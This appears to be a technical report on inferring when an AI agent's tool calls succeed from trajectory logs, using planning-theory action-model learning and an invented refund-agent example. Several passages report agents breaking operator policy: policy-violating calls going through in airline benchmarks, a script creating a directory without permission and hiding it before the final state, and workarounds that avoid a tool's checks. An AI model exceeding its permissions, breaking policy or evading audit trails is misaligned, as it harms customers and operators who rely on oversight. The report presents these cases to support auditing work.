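# Inferring the effective preconditions of an AI agent's tool use from trajectory logs

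## Tools, preconditions and trajectory logs

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as by looking up an order, running a script or sending money. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and returns the result to the model. The harness usually also logs each call, its arguments and its result. Inferring preconditions from these logs means working out from them the conditions under which the agent's calls, and the sub-goals they serve, succeed.

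An agent's operator may well not know these conditions. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* that many harnesses expose only a tool's schema or description. Neither the model nor anyone judging the run from its log can then see the tool's code.

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal. Researchers in that field have studied a version of this problem for decades, trying to recover the rules that actions obey from records of plans that somebody else carried out. Most of the vocabulary for agent logs, and much of the theory, comes from that work.

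### How planners describe an action

The field still builds on the description of actions in *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which presents a problem solver for a robot that moves between places and pushes boxes. The solver represents the world as a list of logical statements, such as ATR(a) for "the robot is at location a" and AT(B, b) for "box B is at location b". Each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For push(k, m, n), which pushes object k from m to n, the precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list holds the statements that may stop being true (robot at m, object at m), and the add list holds the ones that become true (robot at n, object at n). To work out what a push would do, the solver checks that the precondition follows from the current list of statements about the world, then removes the statements on the delete list,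 adds those on the add list and leaves the rest unchanged.

That last convention solved a real nuisance. An earlier system by Green needed explicit axioms for whatever an action leaves alone, for instance that boxes stay put while the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, the technical note that came before the article, proposed to name only the relations that an action affects and to assume that the rest carry over. They wanted to save search effort. For anyone who learns from records the convention has a second use: if a fact differs before and after an action, the action must have changed it. (Business software can break this assumption easily enough, since a colleague or a nightly job may alter an order between two of the agent's calls.)

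*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) gave planning researchers a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for sharing problems and comparing programs at a competition. PDDL has no delete list and writes a deletion as a negated effect. Its designers meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and not to advise which actions to use for which goals. This distinction matters because an agent's log mixes the two. A call appears in the log only if the agent chose to try it in that state, and it succeeds only if the tool accepts it.

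The modern definitions are short, and Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give clean versions of them. A *fluent* is a yes-or-no fact about the world that can change, such as "identity verified". A *literal* is a fluent or its negation. A *state* settles every fluent one way or the other, so n fluents allow 2ⁿ states. An *action model* assigns two sets of literals to every action a: its *preconditions* pre(a) and its *effects* eff(a). The action is applicable in a state s exactly when pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that every precondition holds in s. The state that follows is

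a(s) = { l ∈ s : ¬l ∉ eff(a) } ∪ eff(a),

which is the old state, minus whatever the effects contradict, plus the effects. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each one is applicable in the state that the one before it left, and whose final state satisfies the goal.

A *trajectory* is the record of such a run, an alternating sequence ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ⟩ that starts and ends with a state. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, use the example of a truck that starts at A, drives to B, picks up a package, drives to C and unloads. This trajectory has four actions and five states, and each state gives the positions of the truck and the package. Learning programs usually split a trajectory into triplets ⟨s, a, s′⟩, where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it.

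Planners distinguish a *lifted* action, which has blanks for objects (refunding an order), from a *grounded* one, which has the blanks filled in (refunding order 1042). A program that learns only about grounded actions has to start again with every new object. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model learned for a table with eight blocks, which is useless for a table with nine. For agent logs, the aim is to learn about lifted actions, so that the rules for refunds don't have to be learned separately for each order.

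These definitions come with strong assumptions. Juba and colleagues assume that actions have deterministic effects, that preconditions are plain lists of literals (every item must hold, with no "either this or that"), and that the observer sees the complete state at every step. They consider these assumptions reasonable for digital environments such as video games, or for warehouses full of reliable sensors. A shop's computer system is also a digital environment, and most of the relevant facts are probably in some database, but the log may not include them.

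### What an agent's log holds

The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to tools, includes a sample call. The request contains the tool's name, get_weather, and its arguments, in this case the location New York. The response contains text (72°F, partly cloudy) and an isError flag set to false. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of a general standard for recording what software does, has a similar example with the weather in Paris, and adds an identifier that links the call to its result. So a typical entry contains the call, the arguments, the returned text and often a status, but not the environment's state.

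A harness may also keep the list of available tools, which a client fetches with a separate request in the current Model Context Protocol (2026). This list is of limited help in inferring preconditions. For example, the 2025 sample marks the location as a required argument, but this is a condition on the form of the call, not on the state of the world.

The status flag covers several kinds of failure. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# programmers, isError is true for malformed input, failures of the underlying service and errors of "business logic", with the details in the returned text. A date in the wrong format, a server that is down and a refund window that closed last week therefore all produce the same flag, though only the last involves a precondition in the planner's sense. A call can also go through without changing anything. In the manual by Ghallab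 and colleagues, for example, putting an object in the briefcase when the object is somewhere else is legal but has no effect. Some software tools behave the same way, and for these the absence of an error is poor evidence that the agent achieved what it intended.

Fu and colleagues describe a run using two series. The first contains events, each of which is either a call (tool name and arguments) or a return (tool name and result). The second contains environment states σ₀, σ₁, …, one at the start and one after each completed call. They call the events alone a trajectory, whereas the planner's trajectory includes both series. Events are easy to record, but capturing the full state at every step is often impractical because a real system has large file systems, databases and running processes. Most evaluations of agents therefore use only the text log and the final state.

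In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent that is editing documents runs a script called audit.py. Besides doing its advertised job, the script creates a directory without permission, and a later clean-up step removes it. The log shows that the script was called but not that it created the directory, and the final state shows no trace of the violation. Fu and colleagues' remedy is to decide in advance which facts (fluents, in planning terms) matter and to check only those with read-only probes throughout the run, so that the log contains them. An auditor who starts after the run cannot add probes and must reconstruct the fluents from whatever text the tools returned. For example, if the order lookup returned a purchase date, the auditor can use it to work out whether the order was inside the refund window.

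Agent logs have one advantage over Stern and Juba's trajectories, which is that they include failed calls as well as successful ones. In Stern and Juba's setting, the learner may not experiment and has only successful executions of plans that somebody has already carried out. Language-model agents try calls that fail, and the harness logs each attempt with its error. These failures provide a kind of information about preconditions that successful plans lack.

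### Why planners learn action models from traces

Planning programs need an action model, and writing one by hand is slow and error-prone, even for experts. As far as Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) knew when they wrote *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, people had written every model in the International Planning Competitions by hand. Records of past behaviour are much easier to get. In *Learning complex action models with quantifiers and logical implications*, Zhuo, Yang and colleagues (2010) mention web service logs and the command history of a UNIX machine, which records every command's name and parameters but not the full system state between commands. An agent's tool log is similar to both.

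Five systems mark out the range of what a learner can work from:

- ARMS, from Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007), in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, takes successful plans with little or no information about the states in between, and outputs an approximate STRIPS model that explains most of them.
- SLAF, from Amir and Chang (2008), in *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models*, takes a sequence of actions with partial observations of the state, and outputs all the deterministic action models that could have produced them.
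- LOCM, the system of Cresswell and colleagues, takes nothing but the names of the actions and of the objects they involve, and outputs a complete PDDL model, fluents included.
- FAMA, from Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia (2019), in *Learning action models with minimal observability*, can make do with the first and last state of each run, even when some or all of the actions are missing, and outputs a STRIPS model consistent with them.
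- SAM, the algorithm of Juba and colleagues, takes trajectories with every state in full, and outputs a sound action model, meaning one that allows only transitions the real system allows (they call it "safe").

The outputs differ in how trustworthy they are. ARMS returns a good guess, which Yang and colleagues say may be partly wrong and is best treated as a starting point for a human editor. SLAF keeps every candidate model that the evidence has not ruled out. In Amir and Chang's example, an agent faces a locked door with three keys that look alike, so there are three possible models, one for each key. When the agent tries the first key and sees that the door is unlocked, the other two models are ruled out. SAM returns a single cautious model, which never allows an action that the real system would reject but may rule out some that would have worked.

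*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) deals with the harder case of records with gaps in both the actions and the states, which is roughly the condition of an agent's log.

Planning researchers mostly want a model so that they can plan with it, though Aineto and colleagues list other uses, such as recognising an agent's goal or explaining its behaviour to a user. The use here is closer to those, because the agent already acts and the aim is to find out when its actions work. This means inferring what may be called the agent's *effective precondition*, which is roughly the condition on the starting state under which this agent, with these tools, reliably reaches a given sub-goal.

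### A refund agent and its four calls

An invented example makes the problem concrete. An online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. Four fluents describe the state of a case:

- F: the agent has loaded the order
- V: the agent has verified the customer's identity
- W: the order is within the refund window
- M: a manager has approved the refund

The agent refunds customers with a tool called issue_refund. The tool enforces two conditions, F and W, and returns an error if either is false. Company policy also requires V, but the tool does not check it. M does not affect the tool. A successful call sends the money and changes none of the four fluents, so the precondition is the interesting part of the model.

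The log contains four calls to issue_refund. Somebody has already done the tedious job of working out the fluents from the surrounding text:

| Call | F: order loaded | V: identity verified | W: within window | M: manager approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | success |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | success |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | failure |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | no | failure |

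This log is far tidier than any real one, with no gaps, wrong entries or errors caused by server outages. Using only four fluents is also a simplification, since the tool surely needs a working connection to the bank as well. Aineto and colleagues mention this difficulty, long known as the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list everything a real action needs to have its intended effect.

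Even so, the log covers only four of the sixteen possible states of the four fluents. The tool would issue a refund in the four states where F and W both hold, and the log contains two of those. In the other two, the order is loaded and within the window but nobody has verified the customer. The tool would send the money anyway, in breach of policy, which an auditor would want to know. But V is true in every row, so a reader who did not already know how issue_refund works could not tell whether the tool requires verification, whether the agent always verifies first, or whether these four cases just happened to turn out that way.

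## What counts as an effective precondition

Whether a refund "requires" verification depends on what one means by a requirement. The tool's documentation may mention a condition, its code may enforce one, the company's rules may demand one, and the agent may in practice need something else again. A log blurs these together, so they need separate names:

- The *declared precondition* is the condition that appears in the tool's documentation or schema.
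- The *tool precondition* is the condition that the tool and its environment in fact enforce before a call succeeds.
- The *policy precondition* is the condition that the operator's rules demand before a call, whether or not anything enforces it.
- The *effective precondition*, as before, is what the starting state must satisfy for this agent to reach a given sub-goal reliably.

Declared, tool and policy preconditions apply to a single call. An effective precondition applies to a sub-goal, which may take several calls.

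### Four answers for one refund

For the refund agent, all four can differ. Suppose that the description of issue_refund reads, in full, "Refunds an order. Load the order first." Suppose also that the agent verifies the customer's identity whenever nobody has done so yet, and that customers pass the check. Finally, suppose that when issue_refund rejects an unloaded order, as it did in call 4, the agent now loads the order and tries again. The conditions are then:

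| Kind of precondition | Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | F (order loaded) | the tool's description |
| Tool | F and W (within window) | the tool's code |
| Policy | F, V (identity verified) and W | the company's rules |
| Effective, for "customer refunded" | W | what the agent does with its tools |

Based on the description, call 3 should have succeeded because the agent had loaded the order. It failed because the refund window had closed, a restriction missing from the description.

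Gaps between tool and policy preconditions are easy to find. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents serve simulated customers of an online shop or an airline and have a policy document to follow. The tools check some of the rules, such as by returning an error when a payment method isn't in the customer's profile, but leave others, such as the free baggage allowance, to the agent. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the airline's policy, which states of the cancellation rules: "The API does not check these for the agent".

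Agents do break such rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) ran the open-weight model Qwen3-235B twice on each of 50 airline tasks from the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. In those 100 runs, 26 calls that broke the policy went through. They then added a gate that checked each call against the policy and the database before it reached the tools, and blocked calls that broke a rule. No violations got through, and the share of tasks completed rose from 39% to 54%. The gate turned policy preconditions into tool preconditions. The benchmark's shop already has some of these built in, since its tools reject a repeat of an operation that the rules allow only once per order. Breaking that rule therefore produces an error in the shop's log, while an improper cancellation is logged as a success in the airline's.

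### What documentation leaves out

A tool's declared preconditions are also an unreliable guide to its actual ones. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the servers. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. A language model made the comparisons, and people who checked 400 of its verdicts overturned only 13. The most common mismatch was described behavior that the code doesn't implement. Shi and colleagues mention incompletely documented preconditions as one source of mismatches but don't count them separately, so 9.93% is not an estimate of how many tools have a hidden precondition. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 10,831 servers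 and reports 3,449 cases in which the description misstates a parameter's meaning.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tests how much missing descriptions matter to an agent by removing the documentation from working tools. One test disguised the functions' names and omitted their parameters, but kept the descriptions of what the functions do. OpenAI's GPT-5 kept calling the functions without arguments and completed none of the tasks. It reached 86% after a second model rewrote the documentation using the results of trial calls, compared with 95% with the full original documentation.

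In another test, the agent played chess without choosing the moves itself. On each turn, it picked one of four chess programs, each a specialist in one phase of the game, and that program moved. Without documentation, GPT-5 picked the best program 23.5% of the time, about as often as random choice would. It picked the best program 40.1% of the time with descriptions learned from play and 64.4% with the true ones. The endgame specialist accepts an opening position and returns a legal move, so no error appears in the log. "The game has reached the endgame" is a condition for using the tool well, but a tool precondition doesn't capture it because nothing enforces it.

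Since Hallinan and colleagues removed the documentation on purpose, their results show the harm omissions cause but not how common they are. They also point out that some tools cannot be fully documented. Even a search engine's maker cannot predict how it will rank the results of every query, so no declared precondition for "finds the right page" could be complete.

### The definition and its three settings

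The effective precondition needs a more exact definition than the other three, because it depends on how the agent behaves. Let *s* be a starting state, *g* a sub-goal, *h* a limit on the number of steps (here, tool calls), and *θ* a probability between 0 and 1. The states that count are

E(g, h, θ) = { s : Pr(the agent reaches g within h steps, starting from s) ≥ θ }.

The probability covers everything that can vary between runs from the same state, including the model's random choice of words, the customer's replies and occasional server errors. The effective precondition is a description of the set E, preferably a short list of literals. It makes sense to leave out states in which g already holds, such as those where the customer has already received the refund, because the agent has nothing left to achieve in them.

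The effective preconditions of a tool call depend on the **sub-goal g**. They differ between "issue_refund returned success", "the customer has the money" and "the customer has the money and somebody verified them first". τ-bench scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass this test and still break the rules, for instance by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured the difference on three models. It counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described the policy and the data truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, and respected and answered the customer. With the same agent and tools, this stricter definition lowered Mistral-Large-3's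 success rate on the shop tasks from 68% to 16%.

**The step limit h.** Recovering from a missing condition takes calls. The refund agent needs one extra call to verify a customer. If the order isn't loaded it needs two, because it finds out only when issue_refund fails, and then has to load the order and call again. With the assumptions above and a high θ, the effective precondition for "customer refunded" changes with every step allowed:

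| Step limit | Effective precondition |
|---|---|
| h = 1 | F, V and W |
| h = 2 | F and W |
| h = 3 | W, and at least one of F and V |
| h = 4 or more | W |

With one step, the result matches the company's policy only because this agent always verifies first, though nothing forces it to. With two steps, the result matches the tool precondition. With three steps, it contains an "or", so a learner that assumes plain lists of literals could not express it. Increasing h can add states to E but cannot remove them.

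**The threshold θ.** Suppose the agent starts from the same state 50 times and refunds the customer 47 times. Its observed success rate is 94%, so the state counts at θ = 0.90 but not at θ = 0.95. However, 50 attempts are too few to settle either question, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Even if the true rate is 94%, the chance of four successes in a row is only about 78%. Yao and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, as well as pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

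The two measures can differ widely. When Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the shop tasks, it succeeded in 79% of single attempts. The chance of at least one success in four attempts was 92%, and the chance of succeeding in all four was 58%. If every task had had the same 79% chance of success, those figures would have been almost 100% and about 39%. So GPT-5 must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. An effective precondition is an attempt to distinguish the two groups.

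The right θ depends on how the answer will be used. A shop that wants to leave the agent unsupervised needs a high θ. For a harmful sub-goal, such as "refund sent to an unverified customer", θ should be very low. If a state leads to this outcome one time in twenty, θ = 0.90 would exclude it from the answer, yet it would still cause 500 bad refunds in 10,000 conversations that reach it.

### Needing less than the tool, or more

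The tool requires F, but F is not an effective precondition for "customer refunded" when the agent has four steps, because the agent can make F true. The effective precondition is then weaker than the tool's. In one τ²-bench case, an airline customer has a reservation that meets none of the policy's conditions for cancelling. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benchmark's own solution is to upgrade the reservation to business class, which the policy allows people to cancel, and then cancel it. Eligibility is therefore a policy precondition of the call but not an effective precondition of the sub-goal, since the agent can make the reservation eligible.

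Substituting one tool for another has a similar effect. If the refund agent also has a tool for store credit, which has no time limit, then W matters for "customer refunded" but not for "customer compensated". An auditor will want to know about such alternatives, since using one to avoid a tool's check may also defeat the check's purpose.

An incompetent agent can fail even when the tool and policy preconditions both hold. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, 57 of 200 conversations included a change to the database that the correct solution didn't contain. In 38 of those, the call itself was permissible, but the agent had filled in the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method.

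A single success rate can obscure this kind of failure. Suppose the three failures in the 50 attempts above all involved orders paid partly by gift card, for which the agent works out the wrong amount. None of the four fluents records how the customer paid, so the 94% success rate combines two states, one in which the agent always succeeded and one in which it always failed. Adding a fifth fluent, "paid by a single method", would make the effective precondition stricter than the tool's own precondition and more informative than "94%".

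### Capabilities in planning research

Planning researchers use a similar definition. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) distinguish an agent's *actions*, the basic moves available to it, from its *capabilities*, the changes it can bring about using its own planning or policy (its rule for choosing the next action). In their example, based on the game *The Legend of Zelda*, the actions are keystrokes and one capability is defeating the monster Ganon. A software update can change the agent's capabilities without changing the keystrokes.

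A capability has a precondition and an effect, both lists of literals in a vocabulary the user understands. To find capabilities, the program sets the agent random tasks, records the states it passes through, translates them into the user's vocabulary and drops repeats. Each change from one state to the next becomes a candidate capability, and the difference between the two states gives a first version of its effect.

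The preconditions come from tests. Take the fact "the monster is alive". The capability might need it to be true, need it to be false, or not depend on it. The program picks two of these possibilities, works out a pair of states on which they disagree, and asks the agent to get from one to the other in a simulator by whatever means it likes. In the game, the agent starts beside the living monster and reaches a state without it, so the program discards the version in which the monster must already be dead. (Somebody who has only a log can't ask such questions.)

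Verma and colleagues study a simpler setting than that of a language-model agent, with deterministic actions and a fully visible state, so they need no θ. They formally guarantee that from every matching state, some sequence of the agent's actions leads to the effect, whether or not the agent would choose that sequence. Their tests, however, measure what the agent actually achieves, which is also what the effective precondition describes. The difference showed up in their experiments, where agents that searched for a solution usually needed fewer tests than agents with a fixed policy, because many of the requests didn't fit the fixed policy and so failed.

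*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents a later method that comes closer to the definition with g, h and θ. Each test consists of a starting state, a plan to follow, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and a number of attempts. The goal counts as reachable if the agent reaches it in at least one attempt. This is equivalent to a very low θ, which suits a search for possible harms better than a decision about whether to rely on the agent.

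### Hard cases

Some tools report success but do nothing, or do something other than what was asked. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) describes a search service with a filter for company size. When the range was written as "51,200", the search returned 28,417 results. When it was written as the more natural "51-200", the search returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. The service reported success both times. Under the definition, such a call counts only if g holds afterwards, whatever the reported status. This can be hard to check because the log may contain only the status. For changes to a database, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) suggests reading the record back. If neither the agent nor the harness did so, the run should be recorded as "unknown".

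θ partly solves the problem of luck. An agent that guesses an order number correctly one time in ten will not pass a threshold of 0.90 if the log contains enough attempts from the same state. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a threshold on the chance of success to separate what a model can do reliably from "lucky guesses". But θ doesn't help when accidental successes occur consistently. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. If a given state led to an accidental success every time, it would pass any threshold, but the result would hold only for the agent with this simulator, not with real customers.

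A sub-goal may also have no clear end in the log. The airline's refunds take five to seven business days to arrive, by which time the conversation is over, so the log can't show whether the customer got the money. In practice, g has to be something that can be checked in the log, such as "the payment system accepted the refund", and the auditor has to accept it as a stand-in for the customer getting the money. A run that uses up its h steps without reaching g is a failure. A run that ends earlier because the customer closed the window is neither a success nor a failure, and counting it as a failure would make the effective precondition look stricter than it is.

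Finally, "this agent" has to mean the model together with its prompt, tool descriptions and memory. GPT-5's jump from 0 to 86% came from new documentation alone, with the same model and functions. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B the rules that applied to the current reservation, without blocking any calls, the number of calls that broke the policy fell from 26 to 4. An auditor can treat each configuration as a separate agent, or add the relevant part of the memory to the state, for example as a fluent for "the agent has a note on how to handle gift cards". If the operator rewrites the prompt halfway through a month, the logs cover two agents, and the success rate for the whole month may be wrong for both.

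## Inferring preconditions from successful and failed calls

Suppose an auditor has the refund agent's log but not the code of issue_refund. Each successful call rules out any precondition that wasn't met when the call was made. For example, if a refund went through without a manager's approval, the tool doesn't require approval. Stern and Juba built a learning method on this observation, using only successful calls.

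The method is applied to one call at a time, so it recovers the tool precondition. An auditor could also apply it to whole runs, for instance by counting a run as a success if the customer got the refund within four calls. That would give an effective precondition only if the same starting state always led to the same outcome, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

### The elimination rule

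Take all the triplets ⟨s, a, s′⟩ in which a call to tool a succeeded. A literal that was false before even one of these calls cannot be a precondition. The preconditions must therefore be among the literals that were true before every one of them:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s.

The intersection on the right is the *strictest hypothesis*, the longest list of preconditions still consistent with the log. The left side is the empty set because successes alone can't show that any condition is necessary. A fact may have been true every time by coincidence, and the tool may have no preconditions.

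A similar rule applies to effects. Write s′ \ s for the literals that were true after a call but not before it. Then

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′.

Anything that changed must be an effect, since planners assume that only the action changes the state. A tool's effects hold after every successful call, so a literal that was false after even one of them is not an effect. The uncertain cases are literals that were true both before and after every call. For example, if issue_refund also marked the customer as verified, the log would look the same, because every customer in it was already verified.

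Stern and Juba's model is cautious, listing as many preconditions and as few effects as possible. The learner starts by assuming that every literal is a precondition and that there are no effects. It then goes through the successful calls, removing preconditions and adding effects. A tool that doesn't appear in the log keeps its initial list of preconditions, which includes both F and ¬F. No state can satisfy both, so the model never allows that tool.

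### Why the resulting model is sound

Under the usual assumptions (deterministic effects, fully recorded states and plain lists of preconditions), Stern and Juba prove that their model is sound, meaning that whenever it allows a call in some state, the real system also allows that call and reaches the same next state.

1. *The real tool accepts the call.* The real preconditions are all in the strictest hypothesis. Since everything in the strictest hypothesis holds in s, the real preconditions hold too.
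2. *The call does what the model predicts.* Every effect in the model is real, because the log shows it happening. The model may, however, lack some real effect l. As a real effect, l was true after every successful call. If l had been false before any of them, the log would show it changing and the model would include it. So l was true before every successful call, which puts it in the strictest hypothesis. The model therefore allows the call only in states where l already holds, and there the missing effect makes no difference.

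The extra preconditions make up for the missing effects. If issue_refund had the unobserved effect of marking customers as verified, the model would lack this effect, but it would also allow refunds only for customers who were already verified, for whom the effect would change nothing.

Any plan that works in the model therefore also works in reality, but the model may reject calls that would have succeeded. Juba and colleagues prove that no sound model learned from the same successes can allow more calls. Any literal left in the strictest hypothesis might be a real precondition, so a model without it could allow a call that the tool rejects.

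The rule is cautious, but it generalizes quickly. If two successful calls started from states that differed in ten fluents, the learner drops all ten, and the model then allows the call in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states based on only two examples. This generalization depends entirely on the assumption that preconditions are plain lists of conditions that must all hold.

### What failures add

When a call fails because of the state rather than, say, a server outage, at least one precondition must have been false, but the log may not show which one. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) address this with a *version space*, an idea from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A version space is the set of all hypotheses consistent with the examples so far.

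Storing every consistent hypothesis is impractical, since 50 fluents allow 2¹⁰⁰ lists of literals. It is enough to store the strictest hypothesis, H, and the set G of *most permissive hypotheses*, which are the shortest lists still consistent with the log. A list is consistent exactly when it contains everything in some member of G and nothing outside H. At the start, H contains every literal and G contains only the empty list. The updates are as follows.

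- **After a success in state s**, remove from H every literal that was false in s, so that H becomes H ∩ s. Discard any list in G that includes a literal that was false in s.
- **After a failure in state s**, keep the lists in G that include a literal that was false in s, since they already explain the failure. The other lists would have allowed the call, so they are too short. Replace each one with longer versions, adding one literal from H that was false in s. There is one new version for each such literal.

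A failed call has no bearing on the effects, because the model treats it as never having taken place. It doesn't shorten H either, so the sound model depends only on the successes, and more failed refunds would not add any states in which it allows the call. However, only failures can establish that a condition is necessary.

### The refund log, call by call

The four calls to issue_refund from the earlier example change the two ends like this:

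| After | Strictest hypothesis | Most permissive hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all eight literals | {} |
| Call 1 (success) | {F, V, W, ¬M} | {} |
| Call 2 (success) | {F, V, W} | {} |
| Call 3 (failure) | {F, V, W} | {W} |
| Call 4 (failure) | {F, V, W} | {F, W} |

Call 1 succeeded with the order loaded (F), the customer verified (V), the order within the refund window (W) and no manager's approval (¬M), so only these four literals can be preconditions. Call 2 succeeded with a manager's approval, so ¬M is not a precondition. After these two calls, the tool might still have no preconditions.

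Call 3 failed, which rules out an empty list of preconditions. W (the window) was the only literal in {F, V, W} that was false in that call, so the tool must require it. Call 4 failed when only F was false, so the tool requires F as well.

The sequence of calls can change the intermediate hypotheses but not the final result. If call 3 had come first, the most permissive hypotheses would have been that the tool needs W, that it needs M, and two absurd ones, that it needs the order not to be loaded or that it needs the customer not to be verified. Call 1 would then have eliminated all but W.

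Two lists remain, {F, W} and {F, V, W}. They differ only in whether they include V, so they give the same result for every state in which V is true. More calls for verified customers therefore can't distinguish them, however many the log contains.

A single call for an unverified customer would settle the precondition, if the order were loaded and within the window and no manager had approved the refund (F, ¬V, W, ¬M). If the call succeeded, V would drop out of the strictest hypothesis, leaving {F, W}. If it failed, {F, W} would have too few conditions, and V would be the only literal available to add, giving {F, V, W}. In both cases the strictest and loosest hypotheses become identical, which Aineto and Scala call *convergence*. The updates never discard the true precondition, so the one remaining hypothesis must be correct.

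Because issue_refund doesn't check identity, the call would succeed and send money to an unverified person. An auditor would want to test this on a copy of the system.

### Sound and complete models

Aineto and Scala also define completeness, the converse of soundness. A model is *complete* if it allows every transition that the real system allows, and perhaps others. A plan made with a complete model may therefore fail, but if a state can't be reached in the model, it can't be reached in the real system either. A complete model thus suits an auditor who wants to show that something can't happen.

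The best sound model allows only the transitions that every consistent hypothesis allows. This is Stern and Juba's cautious model. The best complete model allows every transition that at least one consistent hypothesis allows. After the four refund calls, the sound model allows a refund in two of the sixteen states, those where F, V and W are true and M is either true or false. The complete model allows a refund in four states, adding the two in which the customer is unverified.

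The complete model cannot always be an ordinary action model, for two reasons. The first is that its preconditions may need an "or". Suppose that instead of calls 3 and 4, the log had a single failed call, made when the order was neither loaded nor within the window. The missing condition could then be F or W, so {F} and {W} would both be most permissive hypotheses. A complete model must allow the call whenever F or W holds, which a plain list of conditions cannot express. The empty list would cover all these states, but it would also allow the call in the state where it failed. Aineto and Scala therefore give each action a set of alternative preconditions, at least one of which must hold.

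The other reason is that the model may have to allow several outcomes. In the original log, every customer was verified both before and after the refund. The complete model also allows refunds to unverified customers, but the log doesn't show whether such a refund would leave V unchanged or set it to true. The complete model has to include both outcomes, so the action becomes non-deterministic. Two lists of preconditions and eight lists of effects fit the log, which makes sixteen models. These produce only three distinct behaviors: the tool requires verification, doesn't require it and leaves V unchanged, or doesn't require it and sets V to true.

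The effects of issue_refund will also never converge to a single list, because F and W are true before and after every successful call, so the logs can't rule them out as redundant effects. This ambiguity is harmless, since Aineto and Scala prove that all the consistent effect lists give the same transitions when combined with the strictest hypothesis.

Learners without these guarantees can err in either direction. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) describes a system that learns action models by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Given only the action names, it learned 9 of 14 test domains perfectly in every run. In a satellite domain, however, its models were always sound but never complete when the training data included full action arguments. With less informative labels, they were always complete but never sound,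 because they lacked some preconditions.

### How the two models compare in practice

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four domains from the International Planning Competition, which involve stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, running an elevator and pointing satellites. They generated 20 random problems for each domain and solved them with a standard planner. Every step of every solution counted as a success. To get failures, they tried random actions in the states that the solutions passed through.

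| Domain | Successes | Failures | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 66 | 882 | 13.4 |
| Driverlog (trucks) | 169 | 903 | 5.3 |
| Miconic (elevator) | 138 | 381 | 2.8 |
| Satellite | 64 | 166 | 2.6 |

The original domains were too easy because solutions after the second problem contained almost no new kinds of step. Aineto and Scala therefore added parameters to the actions, which gave the learner more candidate literals to eliminate and multiplied the number of distinct successes by 10 to 30.

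They used half of the examples for learning and half for testing, and scored each model by its F1-score, which combines precision (the fraction of calls accepted by the model that work) with recall (the fraction of working calls that the model accepts). A sound model always has perfect precision and a complete model always has perfect recall, so each model's score depends only on the other measure.

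Neither model was better overall. The complete model was usually ahead early on, when the sound model still rejected almost everything, but the sound model overtook it as examples accumulated. The sound model did best in domains like Blocks, where random actions mostly fail because the preconditions are strict, so the true preconditions are close to the strictest hypothesis. The complete model did better in Miconic and Satellite.

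These results don't transfer directly to agent logs, because agents don't try random tools in random states. An agent that has read the documentation will rarely ask for a refund without loading the order, so its log may contain few or no failures for many conditions. But the failures that do occur may be more informative. A random call is likely to violate several conditions at once, which leaves several possible explanations, whereas a competent agent's mistakes are more often near misses like calls 3 and 4.

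A learner can fill the gap by treating calls that never happened as failures. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns action models from images and does this for state-action pairs whose absence from the data it treats as reliable evidence. In two versions of a dinner-table domain, the learned models allowed only 9 and 13 of the pairs missing from the data. Without this negative evidence, they allowed 6,864 and 6,893, and planning got much worse. The same method would give the wrong answer for the refund agent, which never requests refunds for unverified customers, because the learner would conclude that the tool rejects such requests.

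### One rule for all orders and customers

The four refund calls were presumably for four different orders. A learner that treated each order separately would have only one example of each grounded action, so it couldn't intersect examples.

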